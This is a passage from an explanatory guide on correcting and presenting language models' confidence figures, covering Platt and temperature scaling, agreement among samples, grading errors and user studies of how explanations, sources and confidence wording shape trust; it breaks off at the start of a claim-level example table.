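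Platt scaling is a more flexible version that also multiplies the odds by a second fitted number. Both methods need stated figures of 0% and 100% moved slightly inwards first, because their odds are zero and infinite. The table compares the results for the example:

| Stated | Lookup table | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 77% |
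| 90% | 60% | 60% | 71% | 69% |
| 80% | 56% | 57% | 64% | 58% |
| 60% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 44% |

Only Platt scaling moved a figure from above 50% to below it. Temperature scaling cannot do that, which is a serious limitation for a model that always states high confidence and is usually wrong. In Shen's tests, Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of a set of school science questions right and had a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the error to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030.

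*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares all four methods on the stated confidence of two small models. It fits each correction on half of the answers and gives the calibration error on the other half:

| Model and questions | No correction | Lookup table | Isotonic | Temperature | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.057 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
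| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.026 |

On MMLU, the lookup table was worse than no correction. Platt scaling was the best method in all three tests on short factual questions and a close second on MMLU, so it is a sensible default when you have a few hundred answers. With more data, the choice between lookup tables, isotonic regression and Platt scaling matters less. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports calibration errors within about 0.03 of each other for these three methods and finds temperature scaling generally ineffective.

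You can do all of this with standard software. *Pinocchio* (2026) fits both Platt scaling and isotonic regression to stated confidence with scikit-learn, a free Python library. It also keeps the isotonic results between 1% and 99%, so that a small group of answers with no errors isn't assigned 100% confidence.

Fewer than 200 answers can be enough to improve the figures. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected token probabilities on maths problems and saw large improvements with 50 examples. The correction took fewer examples on harder problems, because a model that is nearly always right on easy ones makes few confident errors to learn from.

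### What a correction leaves unchanged

In the example, 24 of the 120 answers given with 95% confidence are wrong. Every correction described here uses only the stated figure, so it gives those 24 answers the same new figure as the 96 right ones. The user learns that about one in five of these answers is wrong, but can't tell which ones.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so Platt scaling leaves it at 0.63 in the example. Shen proves that the error rate at any coverage also stays the same if a correction keeps the figures in order and never makes two different figures equal. Isotonic regression can lose information because it merges groups of answers that had different figures. In Shen's tests, it reduced the average number of distinct figures from 20.2 to 5.3.

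A well-corrected figure can therefore be almost useless for finding errors. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the science questions right, and Platt scaling left it with a calibration error of only 0.051. Its AUROC was 0.509, so using confidence to choose which answers to check would have been little better than choosing at random.

### Agreement as a second signal

Separating answers that share a figure takes new information, and the easiest source is to ask the same question again. Suppose the user repeats the 120 questions that received 95%. The model gives the same answer to 90 of them, of which 80 are right, and a different answer to the other 30, of which 16 were right the first time. The group at 80% has now split into one at 89% and one at 53%. (These numbers are invented.)

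Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined the two signals by simple averaging:

combined score = ½ × share of samples with the most common answer + ½ × average stated confidence of those samples

If two samples both say Canberra, at 95% and 85%, the score is (100% + 90%) / 2 = 95%. If one says Canberra at 95% and the other says Sydney, the score for Canberra is (50% + 95%) / 2 = 72.5%. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice, and measured AUROC:

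| Signal | Samples | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining both signals over two samples worked better than using either one alone over eight. The weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals contributed to the score. The combined score is not a probability, so it needs the same tabulation and correction as a stated figure.

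How you combine the signals can matter on open questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin took ten samples per TriviaQA question from four small models and compared two signals, agreement among the samples and P(True). Agreement had the higher AUROC for two of the models, and P(True) for the other two. Weighting each sample's vote by P(True) did worse than plain agreement for all four. Increasing the number of samples to 100 for one model brought almost no further gain.

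Weighting the answers from several prompts can improve calibration on hard questions. Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, asked each maths problem with five prompts, from cautious to very confident, and used problems with known answers to learn how much weight to give each reply. Their method also reserves some probability for all five answers being wrong. On a hard set, it gave Qwen2.5-7B a calibration error of 0.056, compared with 0.213 for agreement among five ordinary samples. But the answers it selected were right only 45% of the time, compared with 56% for the most common answer among the ordinary samples. On an easier set, agreement among ordinary samples was also better calibrated.

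The main cost is model calls, especially with a reasoning model, which writes a new trace for every sample. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) reports costs for Qwen3-32B on tasks such as sorting reviews and products into categories. Asking for a category and a stated percentage cost 1.7 times as much as asking for the category alone, taking four samples cost 4.0 times as much, and taking four samples with percentages cost 6.8 times as much.

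In those tasks, agreement among four samples had an AUROC of only 0.573, below the 0.661 of a single stated percentage. A second sample is therefore worth testing on a few hundred questions before paying for it on every one. Resampling only the answers in a crowded group, such as the 120 at 95%, costs less.

### When the model repeats its mistakes

Agreement between samples cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that four open models repeated in all 15 further samples. A measure of how much the samples varied had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 for detecting these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but made these repeated ones about as often as smaller models.

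Using a second model may be more useful than drawing more samples from the first. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Tan and colleagues made use of this difference by reading the second model's internal activity. Comparing the two models' answers is easier and might catch many of the same errors, but they did not test it.

When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers to the same question are more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question would match. With reasoning on, the chance rose in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model and from 30% to 49% for the larger one. The share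 of unanimous answers that are right may therefore change when reasoning is turned on, and is worth measuring again.

Althoubi also tested weighting the sampled answers by confidence to choose among them. Over 280 combinations of method, model and question set, no form of weighting reliably beat a plain majority vote. So the combined score is useful for deciding whether to trust the most common answer, but there is little reason to use it to pick a different one.

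### How the prompt can decide a comparison

Whether token probabilities work better than stated confidence can depend on what text precedes the answer when its probability is measured. With an open model, a researcher can place any text before an answer and read off the answer's probability, even if the model originally wrote it in reply to a different prompt.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) did this with five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer:

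| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" | 15% | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that had asked for a guess and its probability | 73% | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability with the bare question, but clearly worse with the original prompt. The better signal changed with the prompt in eight of 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only changes too large to be due to chance. The effect also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

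Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the AUROC of token probability to 0.722 even when the prompt did not mention confidence. This is likely because models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a short answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. These models answered without reasoning first, and Kim and Kang did not test closed commercial models.

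Their checklist for reporting such comparisons translates into these steps:

1. Save the full prompt and settings that produced the answers.
2. Score the answer the model gave, and never the reference answer in its place.
3. Read token probabilities under the prompt that will be in use, and note how the calculation combines several tokens.
4. Write down the grading rule and the answer format before comparing anything.
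5. Report AUROC beside the calibration error, and say how many bins the error uses.
6. Resample the questions at random many times and recompute the difference between the signals. Call one signal better only if nearly all of the results agree.
7. If the model rates an answer from elsewhere, record its source and exact wording.

The wording in the last step also affects stated confidence. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the models gave the main form 11 points more confidence on average than the first alternative listed.

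### Errors in the grading

A correction assumes the grades are right, so grading mistakes carry over into the corrected figures. Suppose a group of answers is really 95% right, and an automatic grader marks 5% of the right answers wrong and 5% of the wrong ones right. The measured accuracy is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, so answers stated with 95% confidence would look overconfident when they are not. Testing more questions does not reduce this error. A person should check a sample of the grades, starting with high-confidence answers that the grader marked wrong.

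The grading rule can have a larger effect than that. Kim and Kang normally accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or the reference contained it. When they required an exact match, average accuracy fell from 49% to 39% on the three question sets where they compared the rules. Exact matching rejects a right answer with an extra word, while the looser rule would accept "Paris, Texas" for "Paris". Althoubi points out that if a grader favours long or short answers, a confidence measure related to length can score well by predicting the grader's mistakes.

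The answer key of a multiple-choice test also needs checking. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose "A" would have scored 100%. After he shuffled the options, the same strategy scored 24.8%.

Replies without a readable confidence figure also belong in the results, because leaving them out would mean testing the system on only some of the questions it receives. Llama 3.2 1B followed Shen's format only 27.7% of the time, and a more forgiving program could recover a confidence figure from 71.6% of its replies.

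### Too few distinct figures

If a model gives only a few different confidence figures, you have few thresholds to choose from. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge whether film reviews were positive, it used only eight different figures and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required moving to the next threshold, which meant rejecting 39.7%.

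If token probabilities are available, the user can average over the digits the model might have written instead of using only the ones it wrote. This produced at least 630 different values instead of eight, and the system then had to reject only 28.1% of answers to reach 98%.

Confidence figures that take only a few values can also distort a comparison of methods. Methods are often compared by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measuring the area under the curve. If the software joins a few distant points with straight lines, the area includes thresholds that don't exist. Agreement among four samples ranked first of five methods with straight lines but last with steps, which show only the thresholds a user could choose.

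### When to test again

A correction applies only to the model, prompt and kind of question it was fitted on. Transfer failed from TriviaQA to PopQA, and it also failed when Shen took thresholds that kept errors below 20% on science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models he tested exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 points. Changing the model is just as risky. When Ma and colleagues applied a Platt correction fitted on a Qwen model to a Llama model, using the same maths problems, the calibration error rose by 0.658.

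A correction fitted under one prompt can make confidence figures worse under another. Kim and Kang fitted corrections to token probabilities under one of two prompts and applied them to the same answers under the other. The Brier score got worse in all 20 combinations of model and question set, whichever prompt they used for fitting.

The user should therefore repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the reasoning setting or the mix of questions. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so an occasional test on fresh questions is also sensible. A small test will detect only large changes in accuracy. If 80% of the original 120 answers given at 95% confidence were right, and a new test has 50 such answers, accuracy has to fall to about 67% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

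## How length and explanation change what users believe

A corrected confidence figure is useful only if it affects what the reader believes, and most readers see it alongside much other text. Assistants usually add an explanation, which here means any text that supports the answer, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached it. Explanations tend to increase people's belief in an answer, which helps if the answer is right and does harm if it is wrong.

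Trust is how much a user believes a model. Appropriate trust means believing its right answers and doubting its wrong ones. A user who accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones trusts the model a lot, but would do as well by accepting four answers in five at random. Zong and colleagues' score for the quality of abstention also works as a measure of appropriate trust, with the user deciding which answers to accept:

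selectivity = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

In percentage points, indiscriminate acceptance scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 100.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. One can change without the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in answers about research papers to their evidence. Its 26 users reported less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

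Lowering users' trust does not necessarily make it more appropriate. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), warnings about the risks of using language models for health questions made people less willing to follow the advice, but no more confident about when to rely on it (3.85 out of 5 with warnings and 3.97 without).

### Longer replies

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people only a question and a model's reply, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini had answered short trivia questions.

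Of the 301 people, 122 saw the explanations the models write by default. The other 179 saw replies that varied in certainty and length. A reply began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in one of three lengths:

- about 9 words, with only the answer and the level of certainty
- 24 to 34 words, with a short explanation
- 64 to 115 words, with a long explanation

(These are median lengths, which differed between the three models.)

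People gave higher probabilities to answers with a short explanation than to answers with none, and the highest to answers with a long explanation. But longer explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 for the long replies and 0.57 for the 9-word ones. That difference may be due to chance, since the data favoured no effect of length by about four to one.

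These explanations were unusual because the researchers had told the models how certain to sound, whatever the answer. Such invented doubts and certainty could hardly help anyone spot errors. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts stuck together.

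The default explanations had no such handicap, but people who read them did only slightly better. The table compares their AUROC with that of the model's own confidence, which the researchers read from token probabilities or measured with P(True):

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
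| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models therefore had much better information about their own errors than their explanations conveyed. The choice of questions probably made this gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly from low to high, which makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence. This selection also kept accuracy low, so people who expected a generally reliable model would overestimate it.

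Participants in the experiment always saw default answers with their explanations. The results therefore show that default explanations are poor guides to accuracy, but they don't show whether people would have been better or worse at judging the same answers without them.

Longer answers are not always more convincing. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an answer's length did not predict how much it persuaded people. But the lengths may have been too similar to matter, because tailoring answers to the user added only 21 words.

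### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The wording of certainty had a strong effect on belief. People gave much lower probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure" than to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and lower ones to those than to "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's actual confidence, p. They used two cut-offs, θ₁ and θ₂:

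- "I am not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "I am sure" if p > θ₂

They applied this rule to replies people had already judged instead of running a new experiment, and kept only the replies whose wording happened to fit it. Suppose the cut-offs were 0.4 and 0.7 and the model's confidence in an answer was 0.46. The analysis would keep the estimate of a person who had read "I am somewhat sure" and drop the estimate of a person who had read "I am sure".

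Among the remaining estimates, calibration and discrimination were better than with the default explanations, although people's calibration was still generally worse than the model's. The simulation can't show how people would respond to a system that always used the rule. They might learn that its expressions of uncertainty were informative and take them more seriously, or they might stop noticing them after many replies.

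Matching the wording did not improve people's own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants read the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. They were right on 51% of the questions with GPT-3.5, which was right on 52%, and on 45% with PaLM 2, which was right on 47%. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

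That is not surprising, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not give a person a better one. In ordinary use, a person could look up the answer or ask someone else, so accurate expressions of doubt are most useful to people who can consult another source.

### Arguments for an answer, and against it

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a group that saw only the answer. The participants were high school graduates who knew some science and maths. They could rarely solve the problems, which came from a competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgment.

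The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw the answer alone. The others also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or a set of arguments for and against it. Another model wrote the explanations and the two-sided arguments afterwards. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Correct judgments | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selectivity (points) |
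|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Supporting explanation | 66.0% | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 64.5% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The supporting explanation raised acceptance from 57% to 66%, for wrong answers as well as right ones. But people who saw only the answer made the worst judgments. People who saw arguments for and against the answer tied with those who saw the full trace for the best judgments, and they accepted wrong answers least often. The arguments could run to 500 words, yet people who saw them accepted no more answers overall than people who saw only the answer. So extra text need not increase belief if some of it argues against the answer.

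Palod and colleagues overstate these results in their abstract. They write that traces and supporting explanations increase acceptance of answers "regardless of their correctness", but the full trace raised acceptance by 14.6 points for right answers and not at all for wrong ones. They also describe the two-sided arguments as the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although the full trace did equally well.

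The introduction goes further, with the claim that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased "false trust" compared with the bare answer. The paper defines this as:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

By that measure, the bare answer was the worst of the five at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for the supporting explanation, 41.9% for the full trace and 40.9% for the two-sided arguments. Palod and colleagues attribute the bare answer's result to the participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other four groups had the same background.

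The paper also reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Each condition produced about 200 judgments, so the margin of error for the difference between 60.4% and 53.8% is about 10 points, which is larger than the 6.6-point difference itself. This margin comes from the formula in the previous section, with the terms for both conditions added under the square root. The true margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and these are not independent. Detecting a real difference of this size four times out of five would take roughly 110 people per condition. The rise in acceptance from 57% to 66% is also smaller than its margin of error. The study therefore can't rank the five formats, but it does give reason to test two-sided arguments on more people and not to assume that a bare answer is safest.

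Two-sided arguments also have a weakness, because the model must argue against correct answers too. For one correctly solved integral, the case against the answer listed mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting −1 for a step that comes to 1, but the solution contained none of them. A reader who can't follow the calculation can't tell these baseless objections from real ones.

People's ratings of helpfulness were also a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They rated the supporting explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the traces, even though a different model had written the explanations afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A confusing trace may have been a useful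 warning sign, which would disappear if another model rewrote the trace as a clear explanation.

### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment separates the effect of explanations from that of sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some of its replies had a one-paragraph explanation, some had three links to sources, some had both and some had neither:

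| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 |

Selectivity was negative for the bare answer because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. The changes between rows are more informative than the levels. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68% back up to 77%, undoing most of that reduction.

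People were also less curious when they had an explanation. After a right answer alone, 71% wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When the answer they were given was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right one only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't click. Some of that difference may be because the people who clicked were already more careful.

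The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, unlike some of the links that models provide. They made people more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong (5.43 out of 7, compared with 4.92 without sources). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* mentions earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, so a link can make a false answer look better without anyone opening it.

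Contradictions helped people reject wrong answers. Theta's explanation for the question about Brazil included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not added them deliberately, so other features of those three questions may explain part of the difference.

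A contradiction helps only when the model happens to write one. Better models may contradict themselves less often, and the explanations for their remaining errors would then be more consistent.

Telling people outright that an answer lacks support has a more reliable effect. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and writes an answer based on them. They showed people a good reply and a poorer one to the same question and asked which they trusted more. They then showed both replies again with a truthful note about each, for example that a poor reply had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic. People trusted the better reply more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them.

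In the other 135 comparisons, participants still preferred the weaker reply or trusted both equally, often because the weaker one seemed clearer or more practical. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 judgments. The notes also identified the weaker reply, so the experiment shows that people often heed an honest label but doesn't show that they can find the flaws themselves.

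Seeing two replies side by side probably also made the task easier. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged headlines from a language model, with various kinds of explanation. When people ranked the replies against each other, they trusted those with explanations more and marked down deliberately falsified explanations. When they rated one reply at a time, as chat users normally do, neither difference appeared.

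### Numbers, labels and phrases

The form of a confidence indicator might affect how well it works. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot reply about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the replies were wrong. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed a percentage (85% or 30%), a label for high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, source icons alone, source icons with cautious or confident wording, or no indicator.

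Confidence had surprisingly little effect in any of these forms. On average, people rated the accuracy of replies with high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and those with low confidence at 3.62. This effect did not differ significantly between percentages, labels and the other forms. Initial trust was slightly lower with percentages than with labels, but this does not show whether that trust was more appropriate. The experiment also used only two percentages, so it could not test their main advantage, which is that they can express finer differences in confidence.

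The effect of the indicator disappeared once people learned whether the reply was right. A wrong reply lowered trust by 1.4 points on the five-point scale, and a right one raised it by about 0.5. Trust also fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence. A developer who exaggerates a model's confidence may therefore gain a little trust at first and lose more later.

One reason for the weak effect may be that people disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who interpreted a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the reply that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Some changed their interpretation during the interview. A display could avoid much of this confusion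 by replacing "Confidence: 80%" with "Chance that this answer is right: 80%", though the researchers did not test that wording.

Phrases avoid the word "confidence", but small changes in them can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
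| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" differ by 32 points, which few writers would expect. The exact percentages may be unreliable because they are all multiples of four, which is consistent with only about 25 judgments per phrase. The wide range still matters for anyone who wants to express a 70% chance in words.

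*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how models interpret phrases like "unlikely" with an average from 20 earlier studies of people and found good agreement. But individuals assign quite different probabilities to the same phrase, so a model that matches the average can still mislead a particular reader. A percentage removes this ambiguity, though the reader may still use it poorly.

The accuracy of stated confidence matters more than whether it is given as a number or a phrase. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of answers with confident wording. The paper estimates how often someone would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer by multiplying reliance rates like this one by how often each model was overconfident. The estimate was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

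In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how well-calibrated and poorly calibrated confidence scores affected 184 people solving logic puzzles. High confidence led people to accept wrong recommendations, and misplaced low confidence led them to reject right ones. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20%. Unlike the people in Warren's experiment, these participants made many decisions of their own, which may be why confidence had a much larger effect. Correcting the confidence scores first, as described in the previous section, therefore helps more than redesigning the label.

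More detailed uncertainty signals do not always improve users' judgment. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared signals for single words, for the relations between parts of an answer, and for the whole answer. The word-level signals made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. The signals for relations made people check outside sources less often, perhaps because the checking seemed to have been done already. The signal for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers.

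Earlier attempts to reduce overreliance had a similar problem. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three methods, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain text, on 400 people. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, the methods reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance, so people presumably also rejected more good advice.

### Readers who can check

The best argument for explanations is that a capable reader can check them. A stated confidence of 60% is a reason to look for a mistake, but it doesn't show where the mistake might be. An explanation can reveal a false assumption or a faulty step, so the reader may be able to correct the answer rather than just reject it.

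Kim and colleagues saw this when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, spotted the wrong assumption and gave the right answer. Nobody shown only the enormous final number would have had a reason to think about the size of the board.

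Palod and colleagues' results offer some support for this argument. Before seeing each answer, people said how familiar the problem was. Those who thought they might solve it with more time judged 47% of bare answers correctly, 61% with a supporting explanation, 62% with the full trace and 64% with arguments for and against. Among those who could not solve it, a supporting explanation raised accuracy only from 47% to 51%. People who knew the answer immediately judged 80% of bare answers correctly, and no explanation improved on that. Explanations may therefore be most useful to people who can follow a solution but could not quickly produce one. These groups are smaller than the original 25 people, so the pattern needs a larger test.

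People may not check an explanation even when they can. Warren and colleagues' wrong physics reply gave the formula for acceleration as mass times force, so its answer for a 2 kg block under a force of 4 N was 8 metres per second squared instead of 2. Anyone who remembered the correct formula could have caught this. But across all three topics, people rated right replies only about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, and the difference was not significantly larger for physics than for the other two.

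Feeling knowledgeable is not enough either. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, not clearly different from the 0.579 for everyone else. Readers need to be able to test the step on which the answer depends, and they need a reason to do it.

This favours explanations that are easy to check over those that are pleasant to read. A calculation, a quoted sentence or the name of a document gives the reader something to test, which a paragraph about why the answer makes sense often does not. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred excerpts from a source to a plain link because excerpts take less work to verify.

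### What to show, and to whom

None of these experiments compared a short answer plus a well-calibrated percentage to the same answer plus an explanation. The bare answers in Kim's and Palod's studies had no confidence figure, so their poor results are not evidence against short answers with calibrated percentages. The results do suggest that a short answer should come with something the reader can use to judge it.

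What to add depends mainly on whether the reader can check the answer:

| Reader | Show with the short answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An expert, such as a pharmacist checking a dose | The chance of being right, the source and any calculation | Can find a faulty step and correct it |
| Someone who could check with a little effort | The chance of being right and a quoted passage with its link | Sources lowered acceptance of wrong answers in Kim's study, and an excerpt saves a click |
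| Someone who cannot check and will act on the answer | The chance of being right, or "I don't know" and a person to ask if it is too low | An explanation may persuade them, but they have no means of testing it |
| A student who wants to understand the subject | A full explanation, preferably after an attempt of their own | The explanation is what they came for |

For the second group, a prompt can ask for something to check instead of an argument:

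> Give the shortest complete answer. On the next line, write "Chance that this answer is right: X%". On the last line, give one fact or calculation I could check to see whether the answer is wrong. Do not argue for the answer.

If the model can search, the last line should ask for the sentence in the source that supports the answer. Without search, it is safer not to ask for sources, because the model may invent them. When a decision matters and the reader has time, the model can also argue both sides:

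> After the answer, give the best reason to believe it and the best reason to doubt it, in one sentence each. If you have no specific reason to doubt it, write "none".

The option to write "none" is meant to prevent pointless objections like those to the integral. Palod and colleagues tested much longer arguments and didn't give the model this option, so this version may work better or worse than theirs.

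Reasoning traces are best hidden by default in a product for the general public, with a button to show them. The full trace did well in Palod's study, and better than the summaries that most commercial assistants show, but it can run to several pages. A developer can also keep the trace for staff who investigate complaints.

Developers can measure selectivity directly by showing two groups of users different versions of the display, including some answers known to be wrong, and recording which answers each group accepts. Average ratings of trust or satisfaction are not enough, because a version that persuades people of everything would score well on both. With 200 judgments per version, only accuracy differences of about 10 percentage points or more can be distinguished from chance. A small pilot can therefore rule out a bad design, but choosing between two reasonable ones requires more judgments.

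## Marking confidence claim by claim in longer answers

Some questions need a paragraph, and a single percentage for a paragraph is ambiguous. Suppose an answer makes five claims, each 90% likely to be true. The reader can expect about 90% of the claims to be true, but the chance that all five are true is much lower. If the claims are independent, it is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Either figure could follow the paragraph, and Warren and colleagues' interviewees read such percentages in both ways.

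Claims in one answer are often not independent. If a model has confused two people with the same name, most of its claims will be wrong. If five claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true ranges from 50%, if no two errors occur together, to 90%, if the claims are always either all true or all false.

### Splitting, rating and repairing an answer

The remedy is to give each claim its own figure. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that works even with closed models:

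1. The model writes its answer as usual.
2. A language model splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns.
3. A checker, which can be another model or a web search, assesses each claim, and software turns the result into a confidence figure.
4. Temperature or Platt scaling corrects the figures.
5. The user accepts the answer, rejects it, looks for evidence on the weak claims or passes it to a person.

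Suppose a model writes this about the physicist Lise Meitner (the answer and the figures below are invented):

> Lise Meitner was born in Vienna in 1878. She fled Germany in 1938. With Otto Frisch, she explained how an atomic nucleus can split. She died in Stockholm in 1968.

| Claim | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
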